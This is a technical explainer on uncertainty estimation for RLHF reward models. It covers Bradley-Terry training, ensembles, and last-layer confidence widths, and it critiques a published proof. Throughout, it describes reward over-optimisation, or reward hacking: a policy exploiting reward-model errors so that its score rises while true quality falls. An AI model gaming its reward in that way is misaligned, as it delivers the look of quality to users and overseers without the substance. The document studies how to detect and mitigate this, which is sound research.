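# Uncertainty estimates from reward-model embeddings in reinforcement learning from human feedback

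## How reward models are trained and exploited

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns from their choices to give any answer a single score, and the language model then trains to raise that score. The reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so some of its scores are wrong, and training tends to steer the language model towards answers whose scores are too high. One remedy is to estimate how far off each score might be and rely less on the doubtful ones. One way to make this estimate with little computation is to use the reward model's last-layer embedding, a vector of a few thousand numbers that the model computes for each answer just before scoring it.

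Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a hand-written reward function, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a robot that helps people around the house. They trace reinforcement learning from human feedback to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. Learning from preferences is useful because comparisons are easier to give than demonstrations, and the person comparing need not be good at the task.

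### From comparisons to a trained policy

Most later work follows the three-step recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the pretrained model (here GPT-3) learns to imitate good answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for labelling, and the fine-tuning data covered about 13,000 prompts. The other two steps start from the resulting model, called the SFT model.

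The next step is reward modelling. For each of some 33,000 prompts the labellers ranked between four and nine responses, and every ranking breaks up into pairs, so that nine responses yield 36 comparisons. To learn from a pair, the reward model needs an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y_c preferred to y_r) = σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

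Here x is the prompt, y_c the chosen response, y_r the rejected one and r the reward. Equal rewards mean that a person is equally likely to pick either response. If one response's reward is one point higher, the chance that a person picks it is 73%, and if it is two points higher, the chance is 88%. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)) over all pairs. A pair that the model ranks correctly by two points adds 0.13 to this loss, and a pair that it ranks wrongly by two points adds 2.13, so mistakes have the most influence on training. Because the formula uses only differences between rewards, adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing, so the zero point is arbitrary. OpenAI set it by shifting the scores until the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

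A reward model is itself a language model with a small alteration. A normal language model ends in a layer that converts its final vector into probabilities for the next token. OpenAI removed that layer from the SFT model and had the network output one number instead. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, write the result as

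r(x, y) = φ'e(x, y),

where e(x, y) is the last-layer embedding and φ is the reward head, a vector of weights of the same length d. The prime marks an inner product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up. All of the network below the head is the encoder. It holds nearly all the parameters, and it brings with it whatever pretraining taught it about language. The head has only d weights, and they come from the preference data alone.

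In the last step the language model, now called the policy, trains against the reward model. The objective is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_SFT ),

where π is the policy, E averages over prompts and over the policy's own responses, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x)) over those responses. This KL penalty charges the policy for drifting from the SFT model. The objective has a known optimum, in which each response's probability is proportional to π_SFT(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), and the formula makes the danger easy to see. Suppose that the reward model overrates one response by a single point and that β is 0.1. The optimal policy then gives that response e^10, or about 22,000, times the weight it deserves relative to the others.

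In practice, training approaches this optimum in small steps, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) or group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In both, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update raises or lowers the probability of each response's tokens according to its advantage, which is its reward minus a baseline. Both also clip the update, which removes any further gain from moving a token's probability more than a set fraction from its previous value. PPO takes its baseline from a value function, a model about the size of the policy that learns to predict the reward. GRPO, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), has no value function. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in that paper) and sets each response's advantage to its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Without a value function, GRPO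 keeps two sets of model weights in memory instead of PPO's three, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Subtracting the group mean cancels any error that is the same for every response to a prompt, but an error on one response changes the advantages of the whole group. If four responses score 1, 1, 1 and 5, their advantages are −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. If the 5 is a mistake, the update makes the bad response more likely and the three sound ones less likely.

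### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation, or reward hacking, occurs when training keeps raising the reward model's score while true quality stalls or falls. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Measuring over-optimisation with people is expensive because they would have to judge new responses at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold reward, to stand in for true human preference. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. The score from a smaller model is called the proxy reward. They trained the policy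 on the proxy reward alone and recorded both rewards.

The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted curves to the gold reward in terms of s, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed s(a − c·log s), where a and c are constants that depend on the reward model. This curve peaks at s = exp(a/c − 1). They also tested best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. The policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. For this method, the gold reward followed s(a − c·s), which peaks at s = a/(2c). They chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better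 than chance. A larger policy did not over-optimise more than a small one.

Random error in the proxy cannot easily account for the fall in gold reward. Suppose the proxy reward were the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting responses with high proxy scores would then partly select for high noise, but the gold reward would still rise, half as fast as the proxy if the gold reward and the noise had equal variance. Gao and colleagues make this argument and conclude that either the noise is less well-behaved or some other mechanism is at work. Distribution shift is a plausible candidate, because as the policy trains, its responses become less and less like those the reward model learned from.

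More preference data postpones the problem, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their theory treats responses as independent draws from a bell curve. A dataset of m comparisons covers at most 2m responses, and the best of that many draws lies only about √(2 log 2m) standard deviations above the average. The attainable gain therefore grows with the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller, so ten times the data makes only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence useful. The square root fitted the peak gold rewards very well (an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy), but a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for that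 proxy (0.990), and the square root fitted clearly better only for the larger proxies. The researchers used best-of-n sampling and reweighted sampled responses, and did not train a policy.

The KL penalty is meant to guard against all this, but it does so only crudely. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had much the same effect as stopping training early. The gold reward at a given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the penalty does not directly address the reward model's errors, and that a policy should move away from the SFT model wherever the improvement is certain. The penalty is the same for a well-supported improvement as for an exploit at the same distance from the SFT model. It can even favor poor responses. Zhai,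 Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* that when the policy samples a poor response that is less likely under the policy than under the SFT model, the logarithm in the penalty is negative and the response receives a bonus. If the reward model also overrates that response, nothing in the objective discourages it.

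### Uncertainty and pessimism

A reward model's output does not show which scores are reliable. A Bradley-Terry probability of 50% can mean that two responses are equally good or that the training data contained nothing like either of them. These are different kinds of uncertainty. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) defines epistemic uncertainty as the kind that comes from incomplete knowledge and can be reduced with better data or models, and aleatoric uncertainty as inherent randomness that cannot be reduced this way. In RLHF, aleatoric uncertainty comes mostly from human disagreement. OpenAI's labellers, for example, agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) simulates the two kinds separately, swapping the preferred and rejected responses in some training pairs to create aleatoric uncertainty and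 using material from outside the training distribution to create epistemic uncertainty.

Over-optimisation comes mainly from epistemic uncertainty. If people are evenly split over two responses, a reward model that scores them equally is correct, and the policy gains nothing by choosing one over the other. But a response unlike anything in the training data may get any score. Noisy labels also increase epistemic uncertainty, because they carry less information, so a dataset of fixed size determines the rewards less precisely.

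The usual way to handle an uncertain reward in training is pessimism, which Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, describe as assigning a lower effective reward where the reward model is uncertain. Overrating a response does more harm than underrating it, because the policy loses only one good option when a response is underrated, while training makes it produce an overrated response more and more often. Some other areas of reinforcement learning favor optimism about the unknown, because an agent that tries a doubtful action soon finds out how good it was. In standard RLHF, the human comparisons are collected first and the reward model then stays fixed, so nothing corrects an overestimate. However, pessimism also holds the policy back from unfamiliar responses that happen to be good, and Zhai and colleagues list this over-caution among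 the limitations of their method.

### Ensembles and their cost

Pessimism requires an estimate of uncertainty, which usually comes from training several reward models and measuring how much they disagree. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) reports that ten reward models trained under identical conditions gave some responses nearly the same score but differed widely on others. Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal such differences. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and size, using five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs on each. The largest models' accuracy on held-out summaries was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time, and their rankings diverged further as a policy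 trained with RLHF.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, turned disagreement into a training signal. They trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed, and compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance,

r_ens(x, y) = mean_k r_k(x, y) − γ · var_k r_k(x, y),

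where k runs over the models and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Say that all five models give response A a score of 2, and that response B gets 5, 4, 3, 1 and 0. B has the higher mean, 2.6. But its variance is 3.44, and with γ = 0.5 its reward drops to 0.88, well below A's. For such sums to make sense the models need a common zero point, which Bradley-Terry training does not supply, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the loss that pulls the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero.

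Coste and colleagues used the gold-reward set-up but also ran a version in which a quarter of the labels were wrong, because real annotators agree only 60 to 75% of the time. In best-of-n sampling, both the minimum and the variance penalty removed over-optimisation with clean and with noisy labels, while the plain mean still over-optimised when labels were noisy. All three rules improved the final gold reward over that of single reward models, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In PPO, the two pessimistic rules only reduced over-optimisation, and eliminating it also required a KL coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. Ensembles also miss errors that all their members share, since these cause no disagreement.

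Ensembles of reward models need a lot of memory and computation. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter reward model needs 14 gigabytes for its weights alone. Five such models need 70 gigabytes, on top of the policy and the other models that PPO keeps in memory, and each must process every response. The same memory could hold one much larger reward model, which Gao and colleagues' results suggest would also reduce over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the best ensembles had members from different pretraining runs, and these take the most computation to produce. A variance estimated from five members is also imprecise. Hahami and colleagues put its relative error at about 71%, and by the same formula, reducing that to 10% would take some 200 members.

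Zhai and colleagues reduced the resources an ensemble needs with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weight matrices and learns a small correction to each as the product of two thin matrices. Their ensemble is one base model with five sets of corrections, and it trains only 1.25% of the parameters of Llama2-7B. Because the members share a base model, they were too similar to be informative. Their uncertainty rose sharply early in training and then barely separated good responses from over-optimised ones. Zhai and colleagues therefore added a loss term that rewards differences between members, which made the uncertainty grow more steadily but lengthened training. For the penalty they used the standard deviation instead of the variance. In their summarisation experiment, the policy still over-optimised when it trained on the ensemble's mean score, but not when they added the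 penalty. The approach saves memory more than computation because, as Zhang and colleagues object, every response still has to go through each set of corrections.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes an ensemble that shares still more, with a single encoder and three linear heads. It reached a gold reward similar to that of three complete reward models. All the members compute the same embedding e and differ only in their head weights φ. The variance of their scores is e'Σe, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the heads, so how much they disagree about a response depends on the direction of its embedding and how tightly the training data constrained the heads in that direction. Zhang and colleagues calculate this uncertainty from the embeddings of the training data, without training extra heads, and obtain an estimated margin of error for each reward,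 called the confidence width. This takes on the order of d² multiplications per response, where d is the embedding dimension. For a model the size of LLaMA-7B, d is 4,096, so that is about 17 million multiplications, whereas a second reward model of that size would need about 7 billion per token.

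## Calculating the uncertainty of one reward

Zhang and colleagues published their method for calculating the confidence width under two titles. The NeurIPS 2024 version is *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*.

The calculation begins with the data matrix

M = λI + Σ e(x, y) e(x, y)',

where the sum runs over every chosen and every rejected response in the preference data. Each term ee' is a d-by-d table holding the product of every pair of entries in one embedding. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a positive number that guarantees that M has an inverse. The confidence width of a response is then

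U(x, y) = b √( e(x, y)' M⁻¹ e(x, y) ),

where b is a constant that scales all widths alike.

M has d perpendicular eigenvectors. The eigenvalue for each one is λ plus the sum of the squared components of the training embeddings along it, so directions with a lot of training data have large eigenvalues. U is b times the square root of a sum over the eigenvectors, where each term is the square of the new embedding's component along that eigenvector, divided by the eigenvalue. A component of a given size therefore adds more to U when its direction has little training data.

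A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Let M be the diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 4, let the reward head φ be (1, 1), and let b and λ both be 1. The squared first entries of the training embeddings then add up to 99, and the squared second entries to 3. Response A has the embedding (2, 0) and response B has (0, 2), so both score 2. For A, e'M⁻¹e is 4/100, which gives a width of 0.2. For B, it is 4/4, which gives a width of 1.0. So A's reward plausibly lies between 1.8 and 2.2, and B's between 1 and 3. If the training data had contained 24 more responses with B's embedding, the second entry of M would also have been 100, and the widths would have been equal.

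The width also grows with the length of the embedding. A response at (0, 4), twice as far out as B, scores 4 and has a width of 2. Its low estimate is 2, compared with 1 for B, so a policy trained on low estimates would still gain by moving further in this poorly covered direction. If b were above 2, moving further would reduce the low estimate.

M contains no preference labels, so swapping the chosen and rejected response in every pair would reverse the rewards but leave all the widths unchanged. The width therefore indicates how far off a score might be, but not whether it is too high or too low. The values of e'M⁻¹e over the training responses always add up to less than d. The Anthropic HH dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, one of the two that Zhang and colleagues use, has about 170,000 comparisons and so 340,000 responses. With d = 4,096, the average of e'M⁻¹e over those responses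 is less than about 0.012, which corresponds to a width of about 0.11b. A response whose width is several times that is unlike most of the responses the reward model was trained on.

### Origin in bandit algorithms

The formula comes from research on contextual bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an option, such as a news article to show a reader, and learns only that option's reward. Each option has a feature vector x. The LinUCB algorithm assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of the features, and it picks the option with the highest x'θ + α√(x'A⁻¹x). θ is the current estimate of the weights, and A is λI plus the sum of xx' over the options chosen so far. The second term is the confidence width, with α in place of b. LinUCB adds the width because trying an uncertain option is informative, whereas a pessimistic method subtracts it.

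Three later papers connect LinUCB to reward models. *Provably Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (Li, Lu and Zhou, 2017) extended the theory to rewards that follow a logistic curve, such as whether a reader clicks. Preference labels fit this case because the Bradley-Terry model is also logistic. *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) tested Neural Linear, which fits a Bayesian linear regression to features from the last hidden layer of a neural network. *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2020) introduced Neural-LinUCB, which applies the LinUCB rule to last-layer features, and proved a performance guarantee for it.

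In the Bayesian version, the weights have a normal distribution centered on zero before any data is collected. Given the data, their distribution has covariance matrix ν²M⁻¹, where ν is the standard deviation of the noise in the rewards. The standard deviation of a predicted reward is then ν√(e'M⁻¹e), which is the confidence width with ν in place of b. In an ensemble with a shared encoder and infinitely many heads drawn from this updated distribution, the heads' predictions would have the same standard deviation. This equivalence is exact only when the noise in the rewards is normally distributed, so it is not exact for preference labels, which are binary.

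A bandit agent updates A after every choice, but M stays fixed while the policy trains. Zhang and colleagues borrow only the width, not the guarantees that Li and colleagues and Xu and colleagues prove. Those guarantees concern the total reward lost over many rounds of choosing and learning, and they do not apply to a policy that trains against a fixed reward model.

### Why the last layer might be enough

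The confidence width covers uncertainty about the d weights in the head, but not about the billions of weights in the encoder. Zhang and colleagues justify this by saying they expect the pretrained encoder to produce useful embeddings even for unfamiliar responses. Errors are therefore more likely to come from the head's weights when the policy starts to write responses unlike those in the preference data.

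They cite two kinds of experiment in support. In the first, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, among others, took networks that relied on spurious correlations, froze every layer except the last, and retrained that layer on a smaller dataset without those correlations. The networks became much more robust, so the encoders must already have computed the right features and the last layer must have weighted them badly. The second kind comes from research on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's unreliable labels. Even after such training, the strong model classified well once researchers fitted its last layer to correct labels.

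Both results suggest that errors in the head are common and can be large, but they don't show that the encoder's errors are small on the odd text a policy may produce late in training. Training a reward model usually adjusts the encoder too, so the embeddings also depend partly on the preference data. Zhang and colleagues list the restriction to the last layer as a limitation and suggest that intermediate layers might give more accurate estimates.

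The bandit experiments offer more direct support, though on much smaller problems. Riquelme and colleagues compared Neural Linear with many other ways to estimate a network's uncertainty. No method won on every problem, but they describe regression on the last layer as "robust and easy-to-tune". Bootstrapping, which trains several networks on different samples of the data, helped considerably on some tasks but failed on synthetic ones that required a lot of exploration. Methods that learned the features and the uncertainty together also had trouble, because the agent had to act before either was stable.

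Xu and colleagues compared their last-layer method with NeuralUCB, which calculates a width from all the network's weights. Their three datasets had between 9 and 54 input features, and each run lasted 15,000 rounds. The last-layer method lost less reward on all three datasets and was faster, taking 783 seconds instead of 19,028 on one dataset and 7,263 instead of 18,579 on another.

That comparison wasn't quite fair to NeuralUCB. Its matrix has a row and a column for every weight, which makes it too large to invert even for a small network, so Xu and colleagues kept only the diagonal. They name this as a possible reason for its weaker results. Discarding the other entries can hide directions that the training data doesn't cover. Suppose 100 training responses all have the embedding (1, 1) and λ is 1. A new response at (1, −1) lies in a direction that none of them covers. The full matrix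 gives e'M⁻¹e = 2, but the diagonal alone gives 0.02, as if the response were familiar. For a reward model with 7 billion weights, the full matrix would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Restricting the estimate to the last layer makes the matrix small enough to use in full.

### Deriving the bound

The confidence width is an upper limit on the error that a wrong head can cause. φ̂ is the head that training produced, and φ* is the unknown head that would give the true rewards. The derivation starts with a confidence region for φ* and then converts that region into a margin of error for one reward.

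The confidence region is the set of heads φ that satisfy

(φ − φ̂)' M (φ − φ̂) ≤ b²,

and b has to be large enough for the region to contain φ* with probability at least 1 − δ. The region is an ellipsoid centred on φ̂, and it is narrow in directions with plenty of training data. In the example with A and B, it allows the first weight to lie between 0.9 and 1.1 and the second between 0.5 and 1.5.

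Zhang and colleagues take the argument for this region from Li and colleagues. Training stops where the gradient of the loss is zero. For a logistic model with one feature vector x per observation, this means that the prediction errors (label minus predicted probability), each multiplied by its x, add up to zero. Each label equals the true probability plus random noise ε. Substituting this into the condition and rearranging gives

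Σ [ σ(x'φ̂) − σ(x'φ*) ] x = Σ ε x,

with σ the logistic function. The left side depends on how far φ̂ is from φ*, and the right side is pure noise. If the logistic curve has a slope of at least κ throughout the relevant range, a given error in the weights must produce a difference of at least a certain size on the left. The error in φ̂ can then be no larger than the noise divided by κ, with M supplying the units. Because the noise terms have mean zero, they largely cancel, and Li and colleagues obtain

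b = (ν/κ) √( (d/2) log(1 + 2n/d) + log(1/δ) ),

where n is the number of observations and ν measures the size of the noise. They also require the smallest eigenvalue of their matrix to be at least 1, so that the data cover every direction to some extent.

The conversion to a single reward uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which the inner product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The error in the reward is e'(φ* − φ̂). Multiplying e by M^(−1/2) and the other vector by M^(1/2) leaves this inner product unchanged, and the inequality then gives

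|e'φ* − e'φ̂| ≤ √(e'M⁻¹e) · √( (φ* − φ̂)'M(φ* − φ̂) ) ≤ b √(e'M⁻¹e).

No smaller limit would hold for the whole region, because some head on its edge changes the reward by the full width. For response B, that head is (1, 0.5), which lowers the reward from 2 to 1.

The formula for b gives very large values for a language model. Noise in a yes-or-no label has ν = 1/2, and the most favourable value of κ is 1/4, the maximum slope of the logistic curve. With d = 4,096, n = 170,000 and δ = 0.05, b is then about 190. Even a typical training response, whose margin of error is 0.11b, would be uncertain by about 21 points. By comparison, a difference of only two points means that people prefer the better response 88% of the time. Larger reward differences increase b further, because the logistic curve flattens. At a difference of four points its slope is only 0.018, which makes b 14 times as large.

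Much of b's size comes from requiring the limit to hold for all possible responses at once. Li and colleagues also prove a limit for any single direction fixed in advance, which lacks the factor of roughly √d and would reduce b to about 12 with the same numbers. But it applies only if the smallest eigenvalue of the data matrix exceeds roughly 34 billion for d = 4,096, and 340,000 embeddings of length one can't raise it above 83. The responses also aren't fixed in advance, because a policy searches for those with high estimated rewards, which favours responses whose errors happen to be large and positive.

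In practice, researchers tune b. Zhang and colleagues choose b² from 1, 5, 10 and 15, so their b is never above 3.9. They explain that too large a region makes training overly pessimistic, while too small a region may not contain the true head. Xu and colleagues likewise set their multiplier to 0.02 in all experiments instead of using the value from their theorem. With multipliers this small, the stated probability of 1 − δ no longer applies. The choice of b changes the size of the widths but not how they rank responses, since b multiplies all of them equally.

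### What the theorem assumes

So far the derivation has taken for granted that the true reward is an inner product of the learned embedding with some ideal head. Theorem 3.1 of Zhang and colleagues allows for an imperfect encoder. With probability 1 − δ,

|r*(x, y) − r(x, y)| ≤ b √( e(x, y)' M⁻¹ e(x, y) ) + constant,

where r* is the true reward. The theorem assumes that the network is infinitely wide and that its neural tangent kernel matrix is positive definite. The neural tangent kernel measures, for any two inputs, how similarly the network's output on each responds to small changes in the weights. If the kernel matrix is positive definite, no input's response to such changes is a combination of the others', so small changes can in principle fit any set of rewards. In a very wide network, training moves each weight so little that the output is almost a linear function of the weights.

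Under these assumptions, the true reward splits into two parts:

r*(x, y) = e(x, y)'φ* + φ₀' ∇e(x, y) (w* − w₀).

Here w₀ and φ₀ are the initial weights of the encoder and the head, w* is a set of encoder weights that would reproduce the true reward, and ∇e is the derivative of the embedding with respect to the encoder's weights at the start of training. The confidence width covers only errors in the first part. The second part is a remainder term from the encoder, and the constant in the theorem bounds its size from above.

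Widening the network does not lower this limit. In the lemmas from Xu and colleagues that the proof uses, the distance from w₀ to w* is inversely proportional to the square root of the network's width, but the limit on the derivative is proportional to that square root, so the two cancel.

Zhang and colleagues drop the constant when they compare responses because it is the same for all of them. But the constant is only a limit on the leftover, which contains ∇e(x, y) and so varies from response to response. If the leftover can be as large as 1, A's true error could be as much as 1.2 while B's is zero, even though B's width is five times A's. The widths therefore may not rank responses correctly by error. The ranking could still be wrong with a perfect encoder, because each width is an upper limit and the actual error can be anywhere below it.

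Xu and colleagues handle the leftover by also assuming that the derivative changes only gradually from one input to another, an assumption that Zhang and colleagues do not list. Combined with the limit on w* − w₀, this means that the difference between two inputs' leftovers shrinks as the network gets wider, which is what a comparison between responses needs. Xu and colleagues say that the assumption holds if the data are suitably well-behaved, and leave a thorough study of it to others. Their analysis also shows that the confidence region is no longer centred on φ̂, because the head is trained on data that contain the leftover. Zhang and colleagues' proof does not include this shift.

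Other assumptions fit a reward model poorly. The limit on the derivative assumes that the initial weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution, but a reward model starts from a pretrained language model. Zhang and colleagues reply that Malladi and colleagues made similar assumptions, with good results, in studying how language models behave during fine-tuning. The argument for the confidence region assumes that each observation has a single feature vector, but a preference label depends on the difference between two embeddings, which affects how M should be built. Zhang and colleagues also require only that κ not be negative, but it must be strictly positive because the formula for b divides by it.

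A method can still be useful when such conditions are violated. The best form of Xu and colleagues' guarantee requires a network width of at least the cube of the number of rounds, or about 3.4 trillion in their experiments. They used a width of 2,000, and the method still beat the alternatives. The theorem is best read as a reason to try the formula. Experiments with a gold reward are needed to test whether the uncertainty estimates track the errors of real reward models.

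### Procedure and cost

Using the estimate takes three steps once the reward model has finished training:

1. Run the reward model over every chosen and rejected response in its training data, and add each ee' to M.
2. Invert M and store the result.
3. For each response that the policy writes, take the embedding that the reward model computes anyway, multiply it by M⁻¹, take the inner product with e, and multiply the square root by b.

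Nearly all of the preparation time goes into running the reward model. For a model the size of LLaMA-7B, with d = 4,096, building M from 340,000 embeddings takes about 5.7 trillion multiplications, roughly as many as the model does to read 800 tokens. Inverting M takes on the order of d³, or 69 billion, multiplications, roughly as many as reading ten tokens. M⁻¹ has 16.8 million entries and takes up 67 megabytes in 32-bit numbers, about half a percent of the 14 gigabytes used by the reward model's weights.

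During policy training, calculating the width for a 300-token response takes less than 0.001% of the multiplications that the reward model needs to score it. Doubling the embedding dimension to 8,192 would quadruple the multiplications for each width and quadruple the storage to 268 megabytes.

M⁻¹ is valid only while the encoder stays the same. Riquelme and colleagues used networks that kept learning, so after each update they ran all the training data through the network again to recompute the features. In standard RLHF one pass over the data is enough, but anyone who retrains the reward model on new comparisons has to rebuild M from the new embeddings.

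## Building the data matrix from comparisons

Zhang and colleagues' data matrix treats chosen and rejected responses as separate observations, as if people had rated each one. But people only compare them, and a comparison gives less information than two ratings. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers the chosen response is σ(φ'z), where

z = e_chosen − e_rejected.

The head φ matters only through its inner product with z. If both responses have the same value in some entry of the embedding, the weight on that entry drops out of the inner product, so the label gives no information about that weight.

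A data matrix for comparisons should therefore add up differences, and the loss function leads to the same conclusion. The second derivative of one pair's loss with respect to the head is σ'(φ'z)zz', where σ' is the slope of the logistic curve. It measures how quickly the loss grows as the head moves away from its best value, and so how precisely the pair determines the head. Without the factor σ', which the Bayesian version below restores, the sum over all pairs gives the difference matrix

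M_diff = λI + Σ zz'.

Let M_single stand for Zhang and colleagues' matrix, and let μ be the midpoint between the two embeddings in a pair. The two matrices are related because

e_chosen e_chosen' + e_rejected e_rejected' = ½zz' + 2μμ'.

M_single thus contains half of each difference term, plus a term for each pair's midpoint. Because of the midpoint terms, a direction can look well covered even if no pair of responses differs along it. M_single would be the right matrix if people gave each response a numerical rating.

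### An example with 100 pairs

Suppose the training data consist of 100 pairs, each with a chosen response at (10, 1) and a rejected one at (10, 0), and that λ and b are both 1. Every difference is (0, 1), so M_diff is diagonal, with entries 1 and 101, while M_single has 20,001 and 101 on the diagonal and 1,000 in both off-diagonal entries.

For a new response at (5, 0), M_single gives a width of about 0.05 and M_diff gives 5. The larger width is correct because the first weight adds the same amount to both rewards in every training pair, so the labels can't determine it. The new response's reward is five times this weight. Two otherwise identical heads with first weights of 1 and −1 predict the labels equally well but give the new response rewards of 5 and −5.

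More pairs of the same kind would not reduce the width from M_diff. With 10,000 such pairs, it is still 5, while the width from M_single falls to 0.005. The width from M_diff can therefore be larger than the width from M_single by any factor.

With the same b and λ, however, the single-response width is never more than √2 times the difference width. M_single contains ½zz' for every pair, and its other terms only add to this, so u'M_single u is at least half of u'M_diff u for any vector u. Inverting the matrices reverses the inequality, so e'M_single⁻¹e is at most twice e'M_diff⁻¹e. The ratio of the widths approaches √2 when there is plenty of data and the two embeddings in each pair are exact opposites, because the midpoints are then zero.

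The width of 5 depends entirely on λ. In a direction without differences, the eigenvalue of M_diff is λ, so the width of the new response is 5/√λ, and lowering λ to 0.01 would raise it to 50. The same change has almost no effect on the single-response width. With M_diff, choosing λ means making an assumption about how large the undetermined weights could be, not just making the matrix invertible.

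### A gap in the proof of the confidence width

To apply Li and colleagues' argument for the confidence region to pairs of responses, Zhang and colleagues define

G(φ) = Σ [p_c(φ) − p_c(φ*)] e_chosen + [p_r(φ) − p_r(φ*)] e_rejected,

where the sum runs over the pairs, and p_c(φ) and p_r(φ) are the probabilities, according to head φ, that a person prefers the chosen or the rejected response. They then state that

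(φ̂ − φ*)' M_single (φ̂ − φ*) ≤ (1/κ²) G(φ̂)' M_single⁻¹ G(φ̂).

Since p_c and p_r add up to one, if one is too high, the other is too low by the same amount. Each pair's contribution to G therefore reduces to [p_c(φ) − p_c(φ*)]z, which contains only the difference between the embeddings. This means the argument can bound the error in φ̂ as measured by M_diff, but not by M_single.

The 100-pair example violates the inequality when φ̂ and φ* have the same second weight but first weights that differ by 1. Both heads then predict the same probabilities, so G and the right side are zero, but the left side is 20,001. The NeurIPS version of Zhang and colleagues' proof contains the same step.

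Replacing M_single with M_diff repairs this step, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives a width for one reward as before. The single-response width, computed from M_single, does not bound the reward's error, and tuning b cannot correct this because the ratio between the two widths varies with direction. The single-response width does measure how unfamiliar a response is, but only experiments can show whether that helps against over-optimisation.

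### Pessimism with the difference matrix

A year before Zhang and colleagues, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed a pessimistic method that uses differences. They treat the encoder as known and fixed, and they estimate the head by maximum likelihood, which means minimising the usual reward-model loss. They also assume that no embedding is longer than L, that the true head φ* is no longer than B, and that its entries add up to zero. With probability at least 1 − δ, φ* then lies in the region

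(φ − φ̂)' M_diff (φ − φ̂) ≤ b², with b = C √( (d + log(1/δ))/γ² + λB² ).

C is a universal constant, and γ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible reward differences. (Zhu and colleagues average over the pairs instead of summing, which only rescales the formula.) The term λB² accounts for directions that the comparisons do not cover. In such a direction the region allows an error of b/√λ, which is at least CB for any λ, so the region constrains φ* essentially no more than the starting assumption about its length does.

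The method next calculates a lower bound on the average reward of each policy π:

(ē_π − v)'φ̂ − b √( (ē_π − v)' M_diff⁻¹ (ē_π − v) ),

where ē_π is the average embedding of the policy's responses over all prompts and v is a fixed reference vector. It chooses the policy with the highest lower bound.

If φ* is in the region, the chosen policy's true value is at least its lower bound, which is at least as high as the best policy's lower bound. The best policy's lower bound is at most two widths below its true value, so the chosen policy falls short of the best one by at most twice the best policy's width. This shortfall is small if the data cover ē_π − v for the best policy, even if they cover no other policy. If the data don't cover the best policy, the same argument shows that the chosen policy does nearly as well as any policy they do cover, or better. Zhu and colleagues also prove that,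 under a coverage condition, no method can improve on this worst-case guarantee by more than a constant factor.

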